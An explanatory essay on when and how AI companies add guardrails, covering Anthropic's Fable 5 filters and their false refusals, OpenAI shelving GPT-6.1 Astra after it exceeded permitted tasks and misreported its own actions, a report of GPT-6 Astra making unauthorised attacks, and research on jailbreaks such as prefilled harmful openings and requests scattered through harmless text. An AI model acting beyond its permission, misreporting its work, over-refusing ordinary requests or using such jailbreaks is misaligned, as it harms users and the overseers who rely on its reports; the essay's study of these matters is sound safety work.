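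The woman in the test picture was not real, so the test did not violate anybody's consent, but Gemini treated her as a real person, and the other products may have too. The Guardian ran the test after a French member of parliament posted a picture of a real Muslim woman that had been altered with unknown software to remove her hijab and expose her arms. A nudity filter would not flag that picture, but the exposure may still humiliate the woman in it. A company that thinks of undressing only as nudity or underwear would not have tested for this kind of alteration.

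### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic set its early rules for a different reason, the risk that its models might help somebody make a weapon. It launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Filters screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security made the model harder to steal. Anthropic expected the filters to affect only a very narrow set of subjects. In September, when it announced Claude Sonnet 4.5, it said it had halved the filters' false positives since Opus 4's launch.

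Fable 5 had much broader restrictions when it came out in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its answers) to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The user still got an answer in many cases, but from a model that Anthropic considered unable to complete the riskiest tasks.

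Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic expected users to get the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate differs widely between users. A novelist might never see the weaker model, while a biologist would have got it for almost every question about work.

Anthropic made the biology filter so broad for two reasons. First, dangerous and beneficial research can look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a person planning harm could present a dangerous request as ordinary research of this kind. Second, a more precise filter would have taken weeks or months longer. The wide safety margin meant that the filter blocked many requests that were almost certainly harmless.

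This was a reasonable trade for most users, but the disadvantages fell almost entirely on one group, which included doctors, students and people trying to understand their own test results.

### What users and testers objected to

A restriction that users could not see drew the angriest reaction. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing the most advanced language models, including some work on very large data pipelines and on low-level code for AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported criticism both from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

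In the statement posted by Willison, Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false refusals. Users can't check this, though it may well be true. If Fable 5 gives a poor answer, they don't know whether the model failed or the safeguard intervened, so they have no reason to report a mistake. Once Anthropic made the restriction visible, developers using Fable 5 in their own software would also get a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new filters.

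The filters also made Fable 5 harder for outsiders to assess. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. A score for Fable 5 could therefore include answers from Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back their private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

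Such records help a company find misuse and could help it find false refusals. But testers keep their questions private so that no developer can train a model on them. In this case, a safety measure deterred some of the outside testers whose work would show how good the product was.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity filter, after the US government lifted its restrictions. Users on Reddit then complained that it blocked many ordinary programming tasks, according to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*. These complaints were self-selected, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of false refusals. Unlike the biologists, though, some of these users had lost help that they had received for a few days in June.

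### Narrowing the biology filter

Anthropic's August update cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%, which shows how large the safety margin had been. If, as Anthropic says, the new filter still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for harm, most of what the old filter caught was harmless by the company's own standards.

Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the filter's new rules. After retraining the filter, the company checked that harmful requests still triggered it. Its announcement doesn't say how many harmful requests got through before and after the change, so the benefit to users is much better documented than the effect on safety.

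Professional biologists gained less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, although by August this was the newer Opus 5. With a better fallback model, users lose less from a false refusal even if the filter doesn't change, but the fallback then needs guardrails of its own. Anthropic explains on a help page that Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, either block a narrow set of risky requests or pass them to a still weaker model.

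Anthropic also began to relax the rules for particular people. It created a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with more permissive biology safeguards, and its filters for Opus 5 and 5.5 use signs of whether an account can be trusted. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner might ask the same question, so no filter can separate them by the text alone. This approach moves some of the risk to the identity check, because somebody who steals or rents a verified account may also get the looser rules.

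The new biology filter won't reach six months until February 2027.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Unlike these products, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reach the public. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

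Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately. These faults are more dangerous together, because a user can undo the damage if a model exceeds its instructions and says so, but may not know anything went wrong if it also misreports what it did.

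A filter would have been a poor remedy because filters detect forbidden subjects, and a model can edit files it was told to leave alone without mentioning any. OpenAI said it would keep the same base model and work on these faults in future versions. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model.

OpenAI had already slowed an Astra release in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model then in development had "critical" cybersecurity abilities, so it expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI also required models to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, before its own staff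 could use them.

After the sycophancy episode of April 2025, OpenAI promised that bad behaviour could block a launch, and it later blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason. Yet in August 2026 it had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a statistically significant fall in the model's self-harm score. OpenAI may have been more worried about an agent acting without permission than about that fall, or it may have become stricter over the summer.

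Doing no worse than a predecessor is also a weak standard if the predecessor has the same fault. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that Britain's AI Security Institute had just reported on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In the institute's simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

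Jackson gives OpenAI credit for cancelling the release but argues that no private company should make that decision. OpenAI cancelled just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A competitor under more financial pressure might have released the model. Jackson's argument is hard to dismiss, since OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result. The case shows that testing can prevent a release when a company is willing to act on the results, but not how often companies have released models that should have failed.

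### Starting strict and starting loose

A company that starts with strict rules and one that starts with loose ones could end up with identical guardrails, but their users would have had very different experiences. People build habits around what a product allows, so a new restriction takes something away, as it did for Replika's subscribers. By contrast, when Anthropic narrowed its biology filter, users got help from Fable 5 that they had never had.

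The order also affects what the company can learn. A strict filter's mistakes are mostly false refusals, which users notice and can report. The company can also review the blocked requests to find the harmless ones. A loose filter mostly errs by letting forbidden content through, which leaves no blocked request to review. The user who got a forbidden picture has no reason to report it, and the person in the picture may not find out for weeks. xAI learned how people were misusing Grok only after users had posted the results.

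A company that wants to loosen a rule can also test the change while the old rule is still in force. OpenAI did something like this with ChatGPT's planned "adult mode". It postponed the feature indefinitely in March 2026 after its age checks had unacceptable error rates and advisers warned that the chatbot could become a "suicide coach", according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Another reason was that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on other products. The existing rule stayed in place, and no user lost a feature.

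By contrast, an update to Google's Gemini app tightened its filters in late August 2026, and users complained that it refused harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to another format. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that the app's rating on Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. The source is an anonymous website devoted to AI's failings, and angry users are more likely to write reviews. The site also cites a report that Gemini's filters still missed explicit pictures, but that report dates from 9 August, more than two weeks before the update, so it can't show how well the tightened filters worked.

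Starting strict delays useful features, or gives some customers a worse product for months while competitors offer a better one. Fable 5's biology users were frustrated even though they hadn't lost anything they had before. The company also has to know what to restrict. OpenAI's tests of DALL-E 2's data filter caught a bias that the company could measure in advance, but tests are much less likely to catch a use that nobody in the company has imagined.

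Testing each step also doesn't guarantee that the sequence is safe. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of forbidden requests at launch, and the company loosens it a little whenever a test with 1,000 such requests shows no clear increase. A rise to 1.5% would mean about 15 leaks instead of 10, which could easily be chance. After four steps of that size, the leak rate would be 3%, three times the rate at launch, yet every test might have shown no clear increase. The company could catch this by comparing each version with the original as well as with the one before.

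As with Sora's rules, the choice of where to be strict was deliberate. Anthropic was strictest about biology, where it feared a catastrophe and most of its customers had little to lose from restrictions. Those conditions probably made it easier to start strict.

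## Filters, retrained models and users who try to get round them

Grok, Sora and ChatGPT differ in so many ways that their histories can't show which kind of guardrail works best. Researchers get closer to an answer by sending the same forbidden requests to a model with and without one added guardrail. They usually report an "attack success rate", which is the leak rate for requests written to get past the safeguards.

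### Filters that survived thousands of hours of attack

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of permitted subjects, such as explanations of household chemicals, and forbidden ones, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model use the list to write requests and replies of both kinds, then translated, reworded and disguised these to add variety. They trained two filters on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

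The researchers first used a prototype to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited 405 people to attack it. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions about weapons with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which would have made it useless as a product.

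For the next version, the researchers trained smaller filters and greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects. On an automated test of jailbreaks about chemical weapons, the leak rate was 86% for the model alone and under 5% with the filters. Across 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Answering took 23.7% more computation. This version was tested only against prepared attacks, not by the bounty hunters.

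The same researchers also compared filters with retraining by sending a sample of the bounty hunters' requests to four set-ups. A model with no safety training leaked on about 16% of them, and one with Anthropic's usual safety training on about 14%. Adding the filter on requests cut this to 2%, and adding both filters cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them through. They had also written the requests to beat the filters, so the test should, if anything, have understated how well the filters work.

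A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its reply so that it looked innocent to a filter that had not seen the request. The researchers replaced the filter on requests with one that reads the request and reply together. To save money, they added a first check that passes only suspicious conversations to a larger filter. In the final version, this check is a probe, a small calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

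| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious holes found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Filter that reads request and reply together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe as the first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious hole here means an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the test questions. Testers found one in the final system after about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design. These small counts are weak evidence that the final system is more secure, because a result at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in seven if the two were equally secure. The saving in computing is much more certain. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal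 jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Both papers come from Anthropic, which sells the products these filters protect, but outsiders did much of the attacking. In December 2025 the researchers tried the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had already been on the market for months. A guardrail is therefore not necessarily weak because it sits outside the model or was added after launch.

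These results are harder to apply to a product like Grok. A person who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and so a 0.6% chance of getting all the answers in a ten-step process. Somebody who wants a fake nude of a colleague has to succeed only once, and can see immediately whether it worked. If one success is enough, the prototype failed, because more than 30 of the bounty hunters' reports included a fairly detailed answer to the easiest question. A chemistry filter can also rely on the subject matter, whereas nothing in a swimsuit picture shows whether the person in it agreed to it.

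### When the filter and the model miss the same requests

Companies often hope that a filter will catch what the model fails to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that if two layers fail independently and miss forbidden requests with probabilities *m*₁ and *m*₂, both miss a request with probability *m*₁ × *m*₂. A model that answers 10% of forbidden requests, behind a filter that misses 5%, would then leak only 0.5%. But if the filter tends to miss the same requests that the model answers, the leak rate could be as high as 5%, and the model's refusals would add no protection.

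Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that real systems often behave more like the second case. Karne prepared 647 harmful requests in three wordings each, from blunt to indirect, without changing what they asked for. Google's open model Gemma 4 answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then tested four widely used text filters, each set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The model had refused 344 of the requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording. The best filter missed 153 of these and the worst missed 321.

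The model and the filters both wrongly treat blunt language as a sign of harm, so adding a second filter of the same sort helps little. With false refusals held at 1% in total, no pair of filters did better than the best single filter when either one in the pair could block a request.

Cunningham and colleagues got better results from combining filters. Their probe and their external filter made less similar mistakes than two external filters did, and averaging the probe's score with the external filter's worked better than using either alone. Karne also tried averaging, but it beat the best single filter for only one pair out of 21. The results may differ because Anthropic trained its filters for one narrow subject, while Karne's were general-purpose. Either way, a company has to measure how often its layers fail together, because it can't assume that they fail independently.

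Most published tests don't separate the filter's refusals from those of the model behind it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted how many of a guarded system's refusals came from each. The filter's share was 0% when the request arrived in a form it could not read, and 41% to 45% when it read a disguised request as the attacker had sent it. The share reached 99% only when the testers gave the filter the plain request behind the disguise, which no real product would have. A good overall result may therefore come mostly from the model, and the next model update could undo it even if the filter doesn't change.

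Checking the output makes a system less dependent on how the user words a request. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this against prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to try to override a model's instructions. Set-ups that filtered the output had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Without its output filter, a set-up with several layers leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, though none of the leaks was severe. These results strongly support output filters where the forbidden output is easy to define, which it was not for Sora's character filter.

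### Retraining and the first words of a reply

In Sharma and colleagues' comparison, safety training cut leaks only from 16% to 14%, which fits an older finding about how such training works. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with versions that had not had safety training. The two versions of each model differed mostly in how they chose the first few tokens of a reply (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time). On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time.

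Much of the effect of safety training came from those openings. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests, but this fell to 2% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they gave the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful material 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, this rose to 57%.

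Training tends to produce this pattern because it rewards whole replies. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely teaches it to stop partway. To teach this, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples of replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, along with ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities. Leaks after five supplied tokens fell from 42% to 3%, and the model became only slightly less helpful on a standard test. A different attack, which adds computer-optimised text to defeat the model, had worked 37% of the time on one test set and 66% on another. After the new training, it still worked 18% to 19% of the time.

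Later research shows that developers can reduce the weakness of shallow safety training, so results from Llama 2 should not be taken to describe today's leading models. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), safety training in stages suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state still shows signs that a reply is harmful well into the reply. These signs become clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn, so a developer could check for them during the reply.

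Safety training can also wear off when a developer trains the model on something else. Qi and colleagues trained the safety-trained Llama 2 to summarise conversations, a harmless task, and its leak rate rose from 1.5% to 23%. Gemma's rate barely changed. When the researchers limited how much the new training could change the first few tokens of responses, Llama 2's rate rose only to 3%. A company that updates its model every few weeks could lose some of its safety training this way without noticing, unless it repeats its tests.

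Retraining may still be a good choice for some products. These experiments measure how well a model resists people who want a forbidden answer, whereas OpenAI's October 2025 retraining was meant to give users in distress better replies.

### What leaving material out can and can't do

Developers can remove harmful material from the data before training, because a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and compared this filtering with circuit breaking, a form of retraining that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary tests of dangerous biology. But when the researchers trained the models further on harmless encyclopaedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the models with filtered data learned nothing dangerous.

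Unlike filtering the data, circuit breaking largely stopped a model from using dangerous text supplied in the conversation. Using both methods gave broader protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the text.

Choosing what to remove took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the models, so for an existing product, nearly all the computing power would go into training its replacement. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), makes a similar point about safety training and data curation in general, which need large datasets and access to the training process, whereas a company can add a filter without either.

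Resistance to retraining is most valuable when people can download a model. Users of Grok or ChatGPT never get the model itself, so they can't retrain it. Even for downloadable models, the protection is limited, since the researchers' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be the bigger obstacle, because their biology documents and tests came from a larger collection that had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce.

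Removing material from training data works much less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web text. They gave every model ordinary safety training, trained it further on harmless maths problems, and then attacked it. The attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model that had learned from unfiltered text, and 43.8% of the time against the one that had learned only from the safest text.

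The researchers think this happens because a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. They got better results by rewriting the material. Adding versions that explained the dangers brought the leak rate down to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and adding lessons about why the requests were harmful brought it to 20.0%. They also marked harmful passages with a warning tag during training and had the model avoid continuations likely to produce the tag, which lowered the rate to 8.4%. The models did about as well as before on general tests, but the rewriting was a large job, with 100 billion tokens in the main set.

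O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results with their own. To explain a laboratory technique, a model needs precise facts that only a few documents contain, but it needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, removing data would have done little to reduce ChatGPT's flattery, since models don't learn to flatter from a small set of documents.

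Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared starting safety interventions at the beginning of pretraining, a fifth of the way through and three-fifths of the way through. The later starts often produced the most robust models under normal use, but starting at the beginning made it easier to steer a model towards safe answers afterwards.

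In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the scandals over pictures. They trained the same image generator several times, changing only how much of its training data was unsafe. Unsafe pictures included violence and weapons as well as sex and nudity. Each model then produced 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to get something unsafe. With the original data, of which 1.2% was unsafe, 20.6% of the pictures the model produced were unsafe. Removing every flagged picture from the data reduced this only to 16.6%, and a stricter removal using four classifiers reduced it only to 13.6%.

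Cleaning the data did not measurably reduce picture quality, so it seems worth doing. But it clearly isn't enough, probably because a generator can combine harmless things it has learned, such as what bodies and faces look like, into a harmful picture.

Data filtering also lets a developer offer two versions of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes giving the public a model without the dangerous knowledge and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete version by adding the missing material later, without starting again. Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, still has the dangerous knowledge, and its filters restrict access to it.

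### From a leak rate to a number of leaks

A filter that does well in a test, catching 95% of forbidden requests, can still let many through in a popular product. If the product gets 6,000 forbidden requests an hour, the filter lets through 300 an hour, or 7,200 a day. Improving it to 99% would still leave 1,440 a day. The harm from a popular product depends as much on how many people try as on how good the filter is.

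Users can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tries 14 times has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^14). An image generator can produce 14 pictures in a few minutes.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can make the figure too high or too low. If a filter always produces the same result for the same words, repeating a request doesn't help. If 5% of users know a method that always works and everybody else always fails, the leak rate is still 5%, but 14 tries are no better than one. But generators vary their replies, so a filter that checks the output receives something slightly different each time. Qi and colleagues note that sampling many replies with varied settings makes a harmful one considerably more likely.

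The assumption fails most damagingly when users share a workaround. Suppose one persistent user finds a wording that always gets through and posts it online, and soon a tenth of the 6,000 hourly requests use it. All 600 of those succeed, and the filter still misses 5% of the other 5,400, which adds 270 leaks. The total is now 870 an hour, nearly three times as many as before, with no change to the filter. The users who copied the wording needed neither skill nor 14 tries. A test that sends each request once, in the testers' own wordings, won't predict this increase.

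The company can try to reduce leaks by setting the filter to block more, but the filter will then refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose the same product gets 10 million legitimate requests a day. A false-refusal rate of 0.5% would block 50,000 of them, about seven for every forbidden request that leaks. At the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, the filter would block at most 5,000, since some of the requests they counted may have been rightly refused. At the 44% of Anthropic's first prototype, it would block 4.4 million.

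Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured both kinds of error for a filter in front of a small open model. The model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts without the filter and 2.4% with it. But the filter also raised refusals of 250 harmless prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. A less strict version, which also reviewed the model's reply in some cases, let through 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from a test full of alarming words, so ordinary users would see far fewer false refusals. Reviewing replies may also add little, since a plain filter with a better-chosen threshold did nearly as well.

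Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better training data can reduce both. Karne retrained one of the filters on harmful requests in all three wordings. It then caught 98% of the indirect harmful requests that the model would have answered, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect language, up from less than 1%, because such language had appeared only in harmful training examples. After Karne added harmless requests in the same three wordings, the filter still caught 89% of the indirect harmful requests that the model would have answered, and it flagged only about 1% of the indirect harmless ones.

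However, the retrained filter flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4% before retraining. Training it on more harmless questions of this kind halved that rate, but the filter became worse at catching some persuasive harmful requests. A company that retrains a filter in the week of a scandal, using mostly examples of the abuse, is likely to run into the same problems. Latitude's filter, which flagged mentions of eight-year-old laptops, may have been an early example.

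### What makes a user base adversarial

The same filter can do well in one product and badly in another because the products' users behave differently. The most obvious difference is the share of users who want something forbidden. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, harmless prompts produced unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time, however much unsafe material the training data contained. The overall rate with the original training data was 20.6%, which implies that adversarial prompts produced unsafe pictures about 23% of the time. The same model would therefore produce about 1.2% unsafe pictures if one prompt in a hundred were adversarial, and about 12% if half were.

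A company's marketing can change that share. xAI gave Grok Imagine a "Spicy" mode, and Replika charged for erotic role-play, so both products attracted people who wanted sexual content. Most users of Google's Gemini probably want something else. Comparing leak rates between these products partly measures differences in their users, unless testers send the same requests to each, as Reuters did in January 2026.

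How easily a user can try again also matters. At a 5% leak rate a user needs 20 tries on average, which is no obstacle when each try takes seconds and carries no penalty. If the company suspends an account after three blocked requests, the chance of success before suspension drops to about 14%. But a simple three-strikes rule would also suspend innocent users. With a false-refusal rate of 0.5%, somebody who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year would be blocked about five times. The company could count only blocks that come close together, or have a person review the account. Latitude's experience showed that both automatic bans and staff reviews can go badly wrong if the filter is poor.

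When users publicly share a way round a filter, others can copy it. Grok's public account made this especially easy, because the request and the resulting picture appeared in the same thread. Users of other products have traded methods on Reddit. We can probably learn little about the effect of sharing from Anthropic's bounty programme, since each attacker wanted the reward and had good reason to keep a working method secret. Sharing also helps the company, because its staff can read the posts and retrain the filter. How much damage a workaround does then depends on how quickly they act.

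Finally, users may know from the launch period that the product can do what they want. Somebody who made a now-forbidden picture with an image generator last week knows that it can make one, and may still have the wording that worked. They have much more reason to keep trying after a refusal than somebody using a new generator, who may conclude that it can't make the picture. No experiment seems to have measured this effect on its own, but it would help explain why Sora's users looked for ways to bring back characters they had already seen in the feed.

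Of these four conditions, only this one depends directly on when the company added the guardrail. It puts late guardrails at a disadvantage, although a better filter could outweigh that. Starting late might also have an advantage, because the company has by then seen what people ask for. Cunningham and colleagues expect that training data closer to real traffic would improve their filters. But a company can also get such data if it launches with a guardrail, since people still send forbidden requests to a product that blocks them.

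## What it costs a company to withdraw a feature

If a filter leaks, a company can stop the leaks by switching the feature off. Google did this for six months with Gemini's pictures of people. xAI refused to do it with Grok's image editor, and OpenAI kept Sora running while it tightened the filters. Withdrawing a feature can be expensive, and usually costs more the longer people have had it, so a company that keeps one on isn't necessarily being careless.

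### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of this problem is Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, a town that has built its suburbs around the car can't go back to trams in a year.

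Changing software can be difficult for a company even when it is quick. Collingridge blamed the inflexibility of mature technologies partly on lead times, and a software company has almost none. OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o for everybody in about a day. But after removing GPT-4o entirely in August 2025, it brought the model back within three days, and Replika's maker reversed its removal of erotic role-play after seven weeks. Both companies could remove a feature overnight, but their customers had come to depend on it.

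The other half of the dilemma, that nobody knows the harms early on, is only partly true of these products. It fits ChatGPT's flattery fairly well, since OpenAI had no launch test for it, but it fits Grok less well, because xAI's risk assessment mentioned sexual exploitation and blackmail. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that with more forethought the companies could have built a safer image tool "at a comparable cost". Still, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a technology's effects often become evident only once people use it widely. Grok's image model, for example, had been available for five months before the abuse increased sharply.

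Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse later, rather than relying on better prediction. For an AI company, this could mean keeping the previous model available, or designing a feature so that staff can remove it without disrupting the rest of the product. Replika's lifetime subscriptions made features harder to withdraw, because customers had paid for years of them in advance.

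A company can also withdraw the newest part of a feature first. When xAI learned of the misuse, the "Edit Image" button on X was less than a week old, so few people can have depended on it. xAI would have lost little by removing the button, but that alone would not have been enough, because users could still tag the @Grok account.

### Patching and withdrawal compared

A company that withdraws a feature loses revenue and some users, who may switch to a rival and never return. It may also seem to admit fault. If it patches the feature instead, it risks legal claims over whatever gets past the patch, and it may lose customers' trust. People outside the company suffer most of the continuing harm, and the company pays for it only if courts, regulators or customers force it to.

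The figures below are invented. They compare withdrawing an image editor for six months with patching it while it keeps running. The engineering work costs the same either way, so the table omits it.

| Cost to the company, in millions of dollars (invented) | Withdraw for six months | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | 60 | 0 |
| Users who leave for good | 30 | 0 |
| Apparent admission of fault | 10 | 0 |
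| Expected claims over further harm (a 20% chance of paying 200) | 0 | 40 |
| Lost trust | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Patching is $40 million cheaper, so the company patches. Suppose the further harm to the people in the pictures amounts to $90 million. If the company had to pay for all of that harm instead of the $40 million in expected claims, patching would cost $110 million and the company would withdraw the editor.

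A fine can have the same effect. Suppose a regulator will fine the company $150 million if the editor is still causing harm in six months, and the company thinks there is a one in three chance of this. The threat adds $50 million to the cost of patching, which again brings it to $110 million. But a fine affects the choice only if it depends on what the company does next. A fine for harm already done is due whether or not the company withdraws the editor.

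A court order to suspend the editor would rule out patching. Even the possibility of an order can have the same effect if it threatens more than the editor. A 10% chance that a court will block the company's whole service, which would cost $500 million, also adds $50 million in expected cost.

Withdrawing a feature would cost a company less if every rival had to remove it too, because users would have nowhere better to go. If half of the lost revenue came from subscribers who would now keep paying, the company would avoid the $30 million loss and withdrawal would cost only $40 million. Competition makes withdrawal more expensive, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure in October 2025, when it declared a "Code Orange" over ChatGPT's growth.

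A good enough patch can make withdrawal unnecessary. If the patch cut the chance of a successful claim from 20% to 5%, patching would cost $30 million and far fewer people would be harmed. But a company has to choose in the first days of a scandal, before anybody knows how well the patch works. The costs of withdrawal are also immediate and fairly certain, while a legal claim may take years.

### What governments could make xAI do

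Governments put pressure on xAI quickly, but few of them could force it to suspend Grok's image editor.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to its *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). xAI introduced its first block on 8 January and extended it on 14 January. This suggests that pressure can lead companies to patch a product before a regulator uses any of its powers. But Ofcom may not have been responsible, because journalists and other governments were pressing the companies at the same time.

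Two countries announced temporary bans on Grok that month. A ban costs a company money from the first day, whereas a fine comes at the end of a long case. But the company can try to satisfy the government by changing the product only in that country. In January, for example, X promised to block certain pictures only where they were illegal. A ban in a small market therefore gives a company little reason to withdraw a feature everywhere.

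Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended suspending Grok Imagine on all the companies' products, but said "I can't force them to do it," as quoted in IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. In its news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), his office explained that it cannot issue orders and called for a law that would let it impose fines. Dufresne can ask the Federal Court to enforce the current law, but he described this as lengthy and expensive, according to *Grok's sexualized deepfakes violate Canada's privacy law, watchdog rules* (2026). The recommendation therefore gave the companies little reason to withdraw the feature rather than patch it. They refused the suspension and agreed to the audits and reports, which let them keep the feature running.

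Anthropic responded very differently to the US government. The day after Dufresne published his findings, the government issued the order that led the company to suspend two of its models for everybody. The cases differ in many ways, but they suggest that the power to give an order matters a great deal.

Ofcom has stronger powers than Dufresne, but they are slow to use. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make advertisers and payment companies stop serving it. These court orders rarely work in an emergency because even a temporary one requires roughly as much evidence as a full one, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested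 that Parliament consider letting Ofcom demand urgent action itself while a case is still open.

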